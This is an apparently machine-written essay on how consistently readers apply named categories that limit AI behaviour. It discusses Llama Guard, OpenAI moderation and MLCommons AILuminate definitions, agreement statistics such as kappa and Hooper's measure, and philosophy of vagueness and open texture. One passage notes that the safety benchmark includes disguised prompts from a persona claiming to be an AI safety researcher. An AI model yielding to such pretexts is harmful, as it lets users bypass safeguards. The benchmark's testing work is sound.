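# How consistently category names can set limits on AI behavior

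## Naming a category as a limit, and how agreement is measured

Companies that build AI systems usually write down the limits on what those systems may do as a list of named categories. For example, a chatbot must not help with "non-violent crimes", or a filter must catch "harassment". Someone then has to decide what falls under each name in each case, and that reader may be a human reviewer, a contractor who labels training data, or another AI model. The limit can be no more consistent than its readers are, so it matters how often competent readers of the same name reach the same answer, and how much of their disagreement better writing would remove. Philosophers, psychologists and librarians worked on versions of these questions long before anyone wrote a content policy for a chatbot.

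Suppose a user asks a chatbot to plan the robbery of a corner shop with a toy pistol, so that nobody gets hurt. One careful reader classifies the request as non-violent crime, because the pistol cannot fire and the plan is to take money without injuring anyone. Another calls it violent, because the cashier will hand over the money for fear of being shot, and robbery is theft by force or the threat of force. Both understand the request and know what "violent" and "crime" mean. Their disagreement matters if an operator treats the two kinds of crime differently, for instance by refusing one kind of request and sending the other to a human investigator.

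### Labels, definitions and specifications

A category label is a bare name. A definition adds a sentence or a paragraph to it. A specification also includes exclusions, rulings on particular kinds of case and worked examples, and can run to many pages. Many current limits are near the short end of this range.

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives two versions of the same 14 categories for Llama Guard, a family of models that Meta trained to check the messages going into and out of a chatbot. A developer can paste either version into the model's instructions. The short version of the category above is just "Non-Violent Crimes". The long version, about sixty words, bars content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" such crimes and lists five groups of examples, including property crimes such as robbery, burglary, arson and vandalism. Because it lists robbery, the long version gives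 a reader guidance on the toy pistol case that the short version lacks.

Meta wrote that list for Llama Guard 3. The newer Llama Guard 4 has its own definitions, which appear in *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of Meta's model card on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Theft, arson, vandalism, threats and intimidation are among the non-violent crimes, and assault is among the violent ones, but robbery is no longer listed. The two careful readers could therefore still disagree, because the hold-up could be called a threat, which is non-violent, or an assault, which is violent.

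OpenAI offers developers a moderation service that sorts text and images into 13 categories, each described in a sentence or two. It describes harassment as "Content that expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target", without defining harassing language. The closest category to non-violent crime is "illicit", which covers advice or instructions on committing illicit acts, with "how to shoplift" as an example. A related category covers the same material when it also refers to violence or to procuring a weapon, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether a toy pistol counts as a weapon. Some descriptions set clearer limits. Hateful content about chess players counts as harassment because they are not a protected group, and the sexual category excludes sex education. OpenAI may well give its own labelers longer instructions than it publishes, and it advises developers to treat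 the model's scores as signals for their own policies, so the published descriptions may not be the full rules that either uses.

MLCommons, an association that runs AI benchmarks, has published something closer to a specification. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out version 1.0 of the association's safety test for chatbots, which has 12 hazard categories. Each category's definition states which responses are acceptable and which are not. A response may describe non-violent crimes but may not enable, encourage or endorse them. Encouraging self-harm is unacceptable, but encouraging someone to smoke or take up an extreme sport is not, because harm is not the aim of those activities.

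Ghosh and colleagues follow the definitions with eight rules, partly to reduce variation among the people who label responses. Labelers must apply the policy whatever their personal views, and they should judge the chatbot's response, using the user's prompt only as context. The chatbot may write a story in which a bank robber urges an accomplice on, but it may not urge the user on. It may give general knowledge of the kind a search engine returns, but not a plan of action assembled from that knowledge. Labelers should flag truly borderline cases for further review. They need only decide whether a response is unacceptable under any category, not which one, and this removes the problem of the toy pistol. The remaining hard cases are those where it is unclear whether a response falls under any category at all.

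In these texts, the same category name can also stand for different rules. Meta based Llama Guard 4 on the MLCommons categories, and both lists include "specialized advice". Meta's definition treats any response with specialized medical, legal or financial advice as a violation, while the MLCommons definition accepts the same advice if it comes with a disclaimer. Two readers who each applied one of these definitions correctly would disagree about many ordinary answers.

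### Indexers and their vocabularies

Libraries have the longest record of applying fixed lists of names to new material. A subject indexer reads a document and records what it is about, using terms from a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of approved subject terms. *12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017) described this work at the US National Library of Medicine, whose MEDLINE database then held over 23 million records. The library's 2015 vocabulary had 27,455 main terms, called descriptors, such as "Lung", and 83 qualifiers that could narrow them, as in "Lung/abnormalities". Indexers also had to add certain tags, such as "Male", wherever they applied. They reviewed the full article and assigned descriptors for its central concepts and for every other topic it discussed to a significant extent, judging for themselves how much discussion was significant.

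Vocabularies, like safety policies, differ in how much they explain. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva (2011), in *Evaluation of controlled vocabularies by inter-indexer consistency*, built three versions of one vocabulary for library science. In the middle version, the entry for "centralized acquisition" shows that the term replaces "centralized purchases" and belongs under "acquisition of documents". The fullest version adds a scope note, which briefly defines the term as an institution buying stock and distributing it to other centres to save money.

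Indexers, like safety readers, have to decide whether each plausible name from a list somebody else chose fits a new document. But an indexer picks perhaps ten terms out of thousands and can easily overlook one, while a safety reader goes down a list of a dozen or so. Some of the disagreement between indexers will therefore come from oversight and different ideas of thoroughness rather than from disputes about what a term means. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva concede that they cannot tell how much inconsistency comes from reading the document, how much from turning its topics into approved terms, and how much from the vocabulary itself. Safety work is harder in another respect, because users disguise requests to chatbots, whereas nobody writes a medical article to deceive its indexer. The MLCommons test includes prompts from a persona who offers excuses such as being an AI safety researcher.

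### Four things that people call ambiguity

When readers disagree about a category, someone usually calls it ambiguous. That word covers at least four different problems that need different solutions.

A word may have two meanings. "Hacking" can mean breaking into a computer or tinkering cleverly with one, and a reader who has the wrong sense in mind will misjudge every case. Charles Cutter's rules for library catalogues dealt with words that share a spelling as early as 1876. Policy writers can avoid this confusion by stating which sense applies.

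Vagueness is a harder problem. MLCommons counts intimidation as a non-violent crime. A series of letters to a debtor might run from a polite reminder to a threat to break windows, each slightly firmer than the last. Readers who all understand "intimidation" in the same sense would agree about the letters at either end, but competent and informed readers could disagree about the borderline cases in the middle. Extra wording can shift or narrow that borderline range, and philosophers have written a great deal about whether any wording could eliminate it.

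Definitions can also leave cases undecided. The MLCommons definition of defamation makes it unacceptable to injure the reputation of a living person with a verifiable falsehood, and acceptable to do so to someone who has been dead for at least 25 years. Neither clause covers a person who died ten years ago. The definition of drug crimes includes "unlawfully" using regulated substances but does not specify which country's law applies, although the benchmark treats all places alike. One more sentence would settle either point. An author can keep adding such sentences indefinitely, but only for cases that somebody has thought of.

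Finally, readers may understand a rule perfectly and dislike it. The MLCommons category "hate" allows a chatbot to demean people for their profession, political affiliation or criminal history, because it protects only sensitive personal characteristics. A labeler who thinks contempt for former prisoners is as bad as contempt for a religion disagrees with the policy's values, and clearer wording won't change that. The instruction to set personal views aside tells this labeler to apply the policy's values instead, but a person who is tired by the two-hundredth item may not follow it.

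One case can involve several of these at once. Most of the lists above lack a ruling on the toy pistol, which is also a borderline case of violence. Some readers will also want to mark it as violent because they think robbers deserve no leniency. Slips, such as skipping a line or clicking the wrong box, add to the disagreement. Residual disagreement, which remains after someone has corrected the slips and written the missing rulings, matters most for the design of limits. A count of how often two readers differ combines all these kinds of disagreement, and the result also depends heavily on the counting method.

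### The measures

Agreement also doesn't guarantee quality. Iivonen (1993), in *Johdonmukaisuuden laskeminen tiedon tallennuksen ja haun tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish review of ways to calculate consistency, imagines two ice fishers who act very consistently with each other when they ignore the same warnings, set out from the same cove at the same moment and fall through the same thin ice.

The common measures of agreement all start from the same counts. Suppose two readers each answer the same *N* yes-or-no questions. The first says yes to *a* of them, the second says yes to *b*, and both say yes to *c*.

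Raw agreement is the share of all *N* decisions on which the two readers match, including those where both say no. Hooper's measure, which is common in library research, leaves those out. It divides the number of terms both indexers used by the number of different terms either used. Positive agreement, which library researchers call Rolling's measure, also leaves out decisions where both say no, but it counts each shared term twice, once for each reader. *Investigating Keyphrase Indexing with Text Denoising* (2012) points out that Hooper's measure is the Jaccard coefficient and Rolling's is the Dice coefficient, both of which statisticians already had.

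Kappa corrects for the fact that two readers who answered at random would still agree some of the time. It measures how much the readers' agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the most it could exceed chance. The formula, which *Classifying Chinese Questions Related to Health Care Posted by Consumers* also gives, is (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e), where *P*o is the raw agreement and *P*e is the agreement expected by chance. For two readers making yes-or-no decisions on *N* items, *P*e is [*ab* + (*N* − *a*)(*N* − *b*)] / *N*², where *a* and *b* are the numbers of items each reader marked yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

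Suppose two indexers each assign 10 terms to the same article from the vocabulary of 27,455, and 7 of the terms are the same. Together they have used 13 different terms. They differ on 6 of these and match on the other 27,449 terms in the vocabulary, nearly all of which neither would have considered.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (*N* − *a* − *b* + 2*c*) / *N* | 99.98% |
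| Hooper's measure | *c* / (*a* + *b* − *c*) | 54% |
| Positive agreement | 2*c* / (*a* + *b*) | 70% |
| Kappa | (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e) | 0.70 |

All four results describe the same two lists of terms. Raw agreement is useless here because two indexers with no terms in common would still score 99.93%.

Kappa equals positive agreement here because the vocabulary is so large that chance alone would give the two indexers only about 0.004 shared terms, leaving almost no chance agreement to correct for. *F-measure* (2025), a statistical note with code, demonstrates the general result from a 2005 paper by George Hripcsak that kappa approaches positive agreement as the number of terms that neither indexer chose grows. With a short list, the two measures differ. If the same indexers had each chosen 10 terms from a list of 100 and shared 7, kappa would be 0.67. With a list of 20, kappa would be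 0.40, although Hooper's measure and positive agreement would not change.

When each reader must put a case into exactly one of many categories, chance agreement is close to zero, so kappa is close to raw agreement. The study of Chinese health questions used raw agreement instead of kappa for this reason. It therefore helps to know what decision the readers were making before interpreting a kappa.

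Kappa can also be very low when one answer dominates. In *Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection*, experts checked health websites against the criteria of a code of conduct. They agreed 79.63% of the time on one criterion, complementarity, but kappa was −0.113, which is worse than chance. On another, justifiability, they agreed less often, 74% of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.463. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Two readers each pass 90 of 100 websites and fail 10, but they fail different ones. They agree on 80 sites, while chance predicts agreement on 82, so kappa is −0.11. The low kappa reflects the fact that they never agree on a failure, but it doesn't mean they disagree about most websites.

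Many annotation studies use Krippendorff's alpha, which belongs to the same family. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers like it because it works with any number of readers, with missing judgments and with ordered scales such as mild, moderate and severe. Alpha also comes to 0.70 for the two indexers above.

### More than two readers

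Hooper's measure compares two people, so for a larger group researchers usually average it over all the pairs. Iivonen gives an example with four indexers and a Finnish book about industrial disputes at a paper company's mills. The first indexer chose "strikes", "Finland" and "wood-processing industry". The second used five terms, among them "strikes", "Finland", "industrial action" and "paper industry". The third used three of the second's five, and the fourth chose "labour disputes" and "trade union movement". The average for the first three indexers is 31.1%. Including the fourth lowers it to 15.6%, because that indexer shares no terms with the others and so adds three pairs that score zero.

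A person reading those lists would say that all four indexers had noticed much the same thing about the book. "Strikes", "industrial action" and "labour disputes" are close in meaning, but the formula treats them as total disagreement. Iivonen separates consistency of terms from consistency of concepts for this reason. Other researchers count similar terms as partial matches. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva, for example, gave half a point when one indexer wrote "librarians" and another wrote "reference librarians". Two studies that both report Hooper's measure may therefore differ in what they accepted as a match.

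An average over a whole set of cases doesn't show whether disagreement is spread thinly or concentrated in a few hard cases, which a policy author needs to know. Entropy measures disagreement on a single case. If a fraction *p* of a panel says yes and the rest say no, the entropy of their judgments in bits is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 0 when all agree and reaches its maximum of 1 when the panel splits evenly. Five judges who split 4 to 1 give 0.72 bits, and a 3 to 2 split gives 0.97. A single dissenter, who may only have misread the question, thus raises the entropy most of the way to its maximum. The same splits look different when we count the pairs of judges who agree. Of the ten possible pairs on a panel of five, six agree when the split is 4 to 1, and four agree when it is 3 to 2.

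Entropy is a rough measure of agreement when the panel is small. Five judges answering a yes-or-no question can produce only three values: 0, 0.72 and 0.97. Entropy can also be low by chance. If a large population of readers would split evenly on a case, five of them picked at random will still be unanimous one time in sixteen, and the case will look clear.

### Converting between them

If a library reports 54% agreement using Hooper's measure and a team of safety labelers reports 70% using positive agreement, the two groups agree equally well. For a single pair of readers, positive agreement equals exactly 2*H* / (1 + *H*), where *H* is Hooper's measure. Applied to published averages, the formula gives only an approximation, which is too high. Iivonen's first three indexers have an average Hooper score of 31.1%, which converts to 47%, but calculating positive agreement for each pair and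 then averaging gives 42%.

Unless a study also reports the share of cases that readers flagged, its raw agreement doesn't show how often they agreed on those cases. Suppose two safety labelers agree on 90% of a set of messages. If each flagged half of the messages, their positive agreement is 90% and their kappa is 0.80. If each flagged only a tenth, positive agreement falls to 50%, meaning that when one labeler flags a message, the other agrees only half the time, and kappa falls to 0.44.

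## Why a category name leaves borderline cases: the philosophy of vagueness

An absolute borderline case is one that no method of inquiry could settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* introduces the idea with the example of a heavy boy. People may be unable to tell by looking whether he is obese, but more information could settle the question. His mother can divide his weight in kilograms by the square of his height in meters and count him as obese if the result is over 30. If he is close to that line, she can consult a weight chart or find out how much of his weight is muscle. Eventually she may have every relevant fact and still not know whether to call him obese. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about why words have such cases and whether anyone could get rid of them.

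### The sorites paradox

Much of the argument concerns a puzzle usually credited to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. Its name, the sorites, comes from the Greek word for a heap, because the original version asked how many grains of wheat make one. The same puzzle arises for the word "child":

1. A one-day-old human being is a child.
2. If a human being is a child at the age of *n* days, that human being is still a child one day later.
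3. Therefore, a human being who is 36,500 days old is a child.

A person of 36,500 days is about 100 years old, so the conclusion is false. Step 1 is plainly true and the reasoning is ordinary mathematical induction, so the likely error is in step 2. But if step 2 is false, standard logic implies that there is some age at which a person is a child and one day later is not, which also seems absurd. The argument works in reverse too. A 100-year-old is not a child, and someone who is not a child today was not a child yesterday, so newborn babies are not children.

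According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), an argument like this needs only three things: a series of cases ordered along a dimension that matters to the word, very small differences between neighboring cases, and a word that clearly applies at one end and clearly does not at the other. Many of the names people use to set limits meet these conditions. The increasingly firm letters to a debtor, for example, form such a series for "intimidation".

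### Where the argument goes wrong

Epistemicists reject step 2 as false. They believe that childhood has a last day and that vagueness is our ignorance of which day it is. Timothy Williamson, who defended this view in a 1994 book, argues that the boundary depends on how all speakers use the word, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. He also explains why looking harder at individual cases would not reveal it. Suppose childhood ends after day 5,000, when a person is 13. Someone who calls a 5,000-day-old a child is right, but would also have called a 5,001-day-old a child and been wrong. The first answer is correct only by luck, so it isn't knowledge. People can therefore know that someone is a child only if a slightly older person would also be a child, which isn't true at the boundary.

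This solution keeps standard logic, in which every statement is either true or false. It also requires a boundary that nobody drew and nobody can find, and even epistemicists grant that their view is intuitively implausible. If they are right, irreducible ambiguity means an unknowable boundary, so when two readers disagree about whether a 15-year-old is a child, one of them is wrong, but no one could ever show which.

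Degree theorists replace true and false with a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the truth of "this person is a child" falls evenly from 1 on the tenth birthday to 0 on the twentieth, about 3,650 days later. Under a common rule that goes back to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, "if A then B" falls short of full truth by however much B is less true than A. Each one-day instance of step 2 is then at least 0.9997 true. People accept step 2 because it is so nearly true, and overlook that thousands of tiny shortfalls add up to a completely false conclusion. Some degree theorists reject step 2 because it isn't fully true. Others accept it as good enough but reject the inference, since a long chain of reasoning can end in a statement much less true than any of its premises.

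Degree theorists hold that some cases belong to a category only partly, and that nobody can remove this partial membership. On their view, a 15-year-old is a child to degree 0.5, so answering either yes or no misdescribes the case. Critics ask where such numbers come from, and why the value should be 0.5 rather than 0.48. Kit Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, raised a different problem. Suppose a patch of color is halfway between red and pink, so that "it is red" and "it is pink" are each true to degree 0.5. The usual rule gives a statement joined by "and" the value of its less true half, so "it is red and it is pink" also gets 0.5. But the statement should be plainly false, because nothing can be both. Fine called such logical ties between borderline statements penumbral connections.

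Fine's alternative, supervaluationism, starts from the idea that speakers have never decided exactly where childhood ends. Many precise boundaries would fit what they have decided, and each is admissible if it respects the penumbral connections. For example, a boundary that makes one person a child must make everyone younger a child too. A statement is true if it is true on all the admissible boundaries, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

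Suppose the admissible boundaries run from the twelfth birthday to the eighteenth. "A ten-year-old is a child" is true on all of them, so it is true. "A 15-year-old is a child" is true on some and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. Step 2 is false on every boundary, because each gives childhood a last day. But the last day differs between boundaries, so no particular day is the counterexample. "Childhood has a last day" is therefore true, even though "day 5,000 is the last day of childhood" is not true, nor is the same statement about any other day. Critics complain that supervaluationists have reintroduced the sharp boundary. Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would require a particular day that is truly the last. In their theory, a word is irreducibly ambiguous when it has several admissible boundaries and none is better than the others, so two readers who use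 different boundaries can both be using the word correctly.

Contextualists think the boundary moves. They compare it to the horizon, which recedes as a person walks toward it. Hans Kamp, who founded this approach in 1981, argued that each instance of step 2 is true when someone considers it, because a speaker who has just called one person a child must say the same of someone a day older. Step 2 as a whole is still false, because no single context can contain all those commitments without contradiction.

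Diana Raffman, another contextualist, predicted that speakers who work along such a series would eventually switch categories and then try to stay in the new one. Someone who goes from blue patches to green ones and then turns back should call some patches green that they called blue earlier. An experiment Raffman ran with two psychologists confirmed this. If the effect also occurs with other categories, the order in which readers see their cases will change some of their answers, and a reader can answer the same case differently at different times without making a mistake.

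Some versions of contextualism hold that irreducible ambiguity exists where nobody has yet drawn a boundary. Stewart Shapiro, for example, thinks that a borderline child can correctly be called a child once a speaker does so and the audience doesn't object. Jason Stanley argues that the sorites paradox survives in a sentence such as "if that is a child, then that is too, and then that is too", where a single use of "child" governs every clause, so its meaning can't shift. Raffman later proposed a theory that doesn't require the context to change. Even if the context is fixed as ballerinas in 2024, a competent speaker going down through the ages could stop applying "old" at 33, at 32 or at 31 and a half. All of these stopping points are permissible and arbitrary, and a speaker who picks one has no grounds for correcting a speaker who picks another.

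Under any of these theories, competent readers can disagree about a 15-year-old. The theories differ on whether one of the readers is mistaken. If Williamson is right, nobody could verify an answer key for borderline cases. On the other accounts, the key would usually record somebody's decision rather than a fact about the word.

Counting people's answers won't settle which theory is correct either. Degrees of truth could explain why more people call a man tall as his height increases, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* shows that sharp thresholds can produce the same smooth increase if they vary. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve centered on 180 centimeters with a standard deviation of 5. Then people will call a man tall 16% of the time if he is 175 centimeters, 50% of the time if he is 180, and 84% of the time if he is 185. Two people whose thresholds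 vary in this way would disagree half the time about the man of 180 and 27% of the time about the man of 185, even though each applied a precise rule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness argues that judges can't avoid deciding borderline cases by admitting that they don't know the answer. The law requires a verdict, so they assert more than their evidence supports, and irrelevant things such as the weather or the order of the cases can affect their decisions. The entry suggests a lottery weighted by how close each borderline crime comes to being a clear one. A lottery would remove the bias, but two courts that each drew lots in the same case would still often reach different verdicts.

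### The edge of the borderline region

Letting readers answer "borderline" replaces one unclear boundary with two. An observer who can say "twilight" no longer has to choose between day and night, but it is no clearer when twilight begins than when night does. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning that some cases are borderline cases of being borderline. Adding "borderline twilight" as another answer would create more unclear boundaries.

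This causes trouble for several of the theories. Supervaluationists have to specify which boundaries are admissible. If the twelfth birthday is the earliest acceptable end to childhood, that birthday is a sharp line, and nobody can say why it isn't a day earlier. Degree theorists face a similar question about the age at which "child" stops being fully true of someone. Mark Sainsbury complained that an infinite scale just has infinitely many sharp lines, and that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". He compares a vague category to a magnet, which attracts cases more or less strongly, rather than to a pigeonhole, which contains them.

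Crispin Wright regards higher-order vagueness as an illusion, and skeptics point out that ordinary speakers never talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply that people also avoid phrases like "a million million million" because they are confusing, even though they make sense. Fine has since taken a more radical position, denying in a 2020 book that any single case is borderline in itself. Someone judging a series of people that runs from clear children to clear adults must suspend judgment somewhere, but there is no particular person about whom everyone must suspend it.

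These positions have much the same consequence for anyone who writes instructions. Careful labelers who follow the MLCommons instruction to flag borderline cases will sometimes disagree about which cases are borderline. A third answer can still reduce outright contradictions, since a labeler leaning toward yes and another leaning toward no may both choose it.

### Family resemblance and open texture

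"Child" is a simple example because it depends only on age, while many categories depend on several features. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Chess has winners and losers, but throwing a ball against a wall does not. Patience has one player, and ring-a-ring-a-roses involves little skill. Wittgenstein found no feature that all games share, only overlapping similarities like those in a family, where some members have the same nose and others the same walk.

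If a category works like this, its author can't give readers a single feature to look for. A new case will usually share some features with familiar members and lack others, and two readers who notice all the same features may weigh them differently. This kind of doubt doesn't require a long series of tiny steps. Suppose someone cuts one head off a two-headed man. Whether he has decapitated the man depends on whether "decapitate" means removing a head or leaving someone headless, and speakers had no reason to decide which until that case came up.

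The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann called a related problem open texture. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* traces the idea back to Wittgenstein's drafts and talks, and one of Waismann's main examples closely follows one of Wittgenstein's. Waismann asked what people should say about an apparent cat that later grew gigantic, or that they could revive after it died. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and the existing use of "cat" doesn't settle which. J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher, gave a similar example of a goldfinch that passes every known test for being a goldfinch and then suddenly explodes.

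A vague word such as "heap" already has borderline cases, while a word with open texture, such as "cat", may have none now but could still acquire one. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* quotes Waismann as explaining that no one can define gold so that "every nook and cranny is blocked against entry or doubt". People define a word for the kinds of cases they have thought of, and there are always others. Waismann made an exception for mathematics. "Prime number" has a closed texture because nobody will ever discover a whole number that the definition doesn't cover. Limits on conduct, however, concern what people do and make, and people keep inventing new things.

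### Vehicles in the park

The best-known discussion of these problems in law is *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, in which the British legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but Hart asked whether it also excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. In Hart's view, a general word must have a core of standard cases that nobody doubts, or people could not use it to communicate rules. Around the core is a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard ones and lack others. Logic can't decide these cases, because it applies only after somebody has classified the facts. The judge has to choose, and Hart thought a good judge would do so in light of the rule's social aims.

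Hart wanted to answer the American legal realists, who emphasized how uncertain the law is. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart thought they had focused too much on difficult appeals. People seldom go to court over cases with obvious answers, so court cases are a skewed sample. Karl Llewellyn, himself a realist, acknowledged this when he said that litigated cases relate to ordinary disputes as homicidal mania relates to normal life. A test of readers that contained only disputed cases would exaggerate their disagreement in the same way. Some legal terms, though, may have no clear core. Schauer suggests "unreasonable" searches and the "best interests" of a child as examples.

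Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, challenged Hart's idea of a core of standard cases in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). He asked what Hart would do if local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. By Hart's account the truck should be a standard case of a vehicle, yet it seems strange that a traffic rule should keep out a monument. Fuller concluded that readers rely on a rule's purpose even in easy cases. They know at once that the rule excludes a noisy car, because it would do so whether its aim was to keep the park quiet or to protect pedestrians.

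Fuller's other example was a law that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who nodded off sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but hadn't yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger slept, but Fuller thought a judge could reasonably fine the man with the blanket and release the passenger.

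Schauer considers the station a better example than the park because the passenger was undeniably asleep, whereas some people would say that an immobile truck is no longer a vehicle. But he also thinks Fuller drew the wrong lesson about language. If the patriots had asked to plant a bed of poppies, no one would have mentioned the rule against vehicles. The truck is a good counterexample only because "vehicle" has a meaning apart from the rule's purpose. Fuller's cases show that applying a clearly worded rule can produce a bad result, not that the wording was unclear.

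Competent readers may therefore disagree even when a term is not vague. In 1889 a New York court decided whether Elmer Palmer could inherit from his grandfather, whom he had murdered. The majority and the dissenting judge agreed that the words of the statute on wills gave Palmer the property. They disagreed about whether to follow those words, and the majority ruled against him. A more precise definition of "will" would not have resolved this disagreement, but an instruction about when to depart from the wording might have.

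Hart softened his position over the following decades. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he wrote that rules are always open to exceptions that no one can list in advance. In 1983 he conceded that the core of a legal rule doesn't have to come from the ordinary meaning of its words. A legal system could instead define it by the rule's purpose or its drafters' intentions, and so let the truck in. But Hart treated this as optional, while Fuller thought that reading rules by their purpose was part of what makes something law. Schauer disagrees with both about exceptions, because some legal systems simply apply the words and accept the occasional bad result.

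### Defining "vehicle" twice

The park authority might still face these arguments if it defined "vehicle." Hart described a judge who treats three features of a typical vehicle as decisive: it is normally used on land, it can carry a person, and it can propel itself. Hart pointed out that a definition based on these features would exclude bicycles and airplanes but include an electric toy car. The definition would also leave doubt about a bicycle whose motor helps only while the rider pedals, because it is unclear whether such a bicycle propels itself.

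The authority could deal with those problems, and with Fuller's truck, by adding two sentences: "Something can propel itself only if its motor can move it while the rider does no work. Toys for young children, and things permanently fixed in place, are not vehicles."

| Case | "Vehicle" alone | Short definition | Longer definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family car | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Ordinary bicycle | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered |
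| Bicycle with a motor that helps only while the rider pedals | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered |
| Electric toy car for a three-year-old to ride | Unclear | Covered | Not covered |
| Electric toy car for a nine-year-old to ride | Unclear | Covered | Unclear |
| Working truck bolted to a pedestal | Disputed | Covered | Unclear |
| Powered exoskeleton | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The extra sentences settle the two cases that prompted them, the motor-assisted bicycle and the small child's toy car, but they create doubt about two cases that the short definition covered. "Young" is as vague as "child", and a truck that someone could unbolt in an afternoon may or may not be "permanently" fixed. Schauer describes a range of possible memorials, from a bronzed tank with its moving parts welded together to a working truck without its keys. The short definition gave a clear answer about the truck,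 but one that many people would think silly. The longer definition allows a sensible answer, but readers can disagree about what "permanently" means.

The authority could make its wording more precise again by replacing "young children" with "children under six" and "permanently fixed" with "welded to a base". The exoskeleton, a motorized frame that a walker straps to the legs, poses a different problem because it is unclear whether the frame carries the walker or is only worn. "Carry a person" seemed precise because the drafter was thinking of seats.

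Stipulating a definition works best when the definition can use a number. A law that defines a child as anyone under 18 leaves almost no borderline cases, and two clerks with the same birth certificate will nearly always agree. But the law replaces the ordinary concept with a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness points out that nobody can make "child" literally mean a person under 18 just by deciding to, and a law that uses the word this way departs from its ordinary meaning for a special purpose. That works well if age is close enough to what the lawmakers care about. "Intimidation" has no comparable quantity to measure, so an author who wants a sharp line has to define it with other words, which have borderline cases of their own.

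Jurists recognized this limit long before Waismann. Hart quotes John Austin, a nineteenth-century English legal theorist, who admitted that difficulties in applying the law would disappear if every rule were perfectly precise. Austin thought that legal codes could remove much uncertainty, but that no system, however skillfully designed, could be completely precise.

### Leaving terms vague on purpose

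Lawmakers don't always want greater precision, even where it is possible. In the 1990s Montana had a law that told drivers to go at a "reasonable and prudent" speed, without giving a number. Lawyers call this a standard, as opposed to a rule such as a limit of 70 miles per hour. A police officer who applies a standard can take account of fog, ice or an empty road, and can stop a driver who is dangerous at 50. But a driver doing 85 on a clear day can't be sure that speed is legal until a court decides, and another court might decide differently. Montana's supreme court struck the law down in 1998 as too vague.

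One case for vague laws is that they let courts add precision gradually, as new cases arrive and circumstances change. This resembles supervaluationism in that judges narrow the range of admissible boundaries over time, so the legislature doesn't have to fix one prematurely. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* argues that Hart favored leaving judges discretion mainly for policy reasons of this sort, and wasn't trying to derive it from the nature of language, although he had borrowed the phrase "open texture" from Waismann. Hart did think some generality was unavoidable. His chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* observes that a large society can't give every person separate directions, so its laws must refer to classes of people, acts and things, and depend on a widespread ability to recognize instances of them.

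Other theorists doubt that the benefit comes from vagueness itself. Ralf Poscher credits generality instead. A general term can cover many different things without being vague, as "prime number" does. David Lanius thinks vagueness has only a strategic use in law. If drivers don't know exactly how much drink makes them "drunk", cautious ones will stay sober rather than risk conviction. This deterrent works because enforcement is inconsistent, so it is a poor model for anyone who wants readers to agree on what a category name covers.

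Hrafn Asgeirsson offers a better reason to trust judges with borderline cases. Judges are no better than anyone else at telling whether a borderline driver is drunk, but if they know what the legislature wanted, they may be better at deciding whether the law should count that driver as drunk. This assumes that judges can find out what the legislature wanted and will understand it in the same way. Schauer defends fixed wording because that assumption may be false. He argues that bad results in some cases are worth accepting to stop judges, bureaucrats and police officers from rewriting a rule whenever they believe, perhaps mistakenly, that they know a better answer.

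## Experiments on what people count as a member of a category

Philosophers usually rely on their own sense of what competent speakers would say about a borderline case. Psychologists have asked groups of people about such cases, such as whether a parachute is a vehicle or a rug is furniture, and have sometimes asked the same people again weeks later.

### The classical view and family resemblance

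Many of these experiments tested what psychologists call the classical view of categories. On this view, a category is defined by features that are individually necessary (every member has each of them) and jointly sufficient (anything that has them all is a member). In the textbook chapter *Concepts*, Klein tries defining a dog as a four-legged animal that barks. A dog that loses a leg is still a dog, so four legs are not necessary. All dogs breathe and have blood, but people do too, so those features are not sufficient. If the classical view were true of a category, two readers who knew its definition could disagree only about whether a case had the defining features.

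Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for shared features in six everyday categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They chose 20 items from each category, ranging from excellent examples to poor ones. For vehicles, a car was an excellent example and an elevator a poor one. Each of 400 students received one item from each category and had 90 seconds per item to list its attributes, so 20 students described each item. Two judges then removed plainly false attributes. They also added an attribute to an item if it plainly applied and another student had listed it for a similar item.

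Four of the categories had a single attribute that all 20 items shared, and the other two had none. In three of those four, that attribute also applied to many things outside the category, such as "you eat it" for fruit. Most attributes applied to only some members, the pattern Wittgenstein had described for games.

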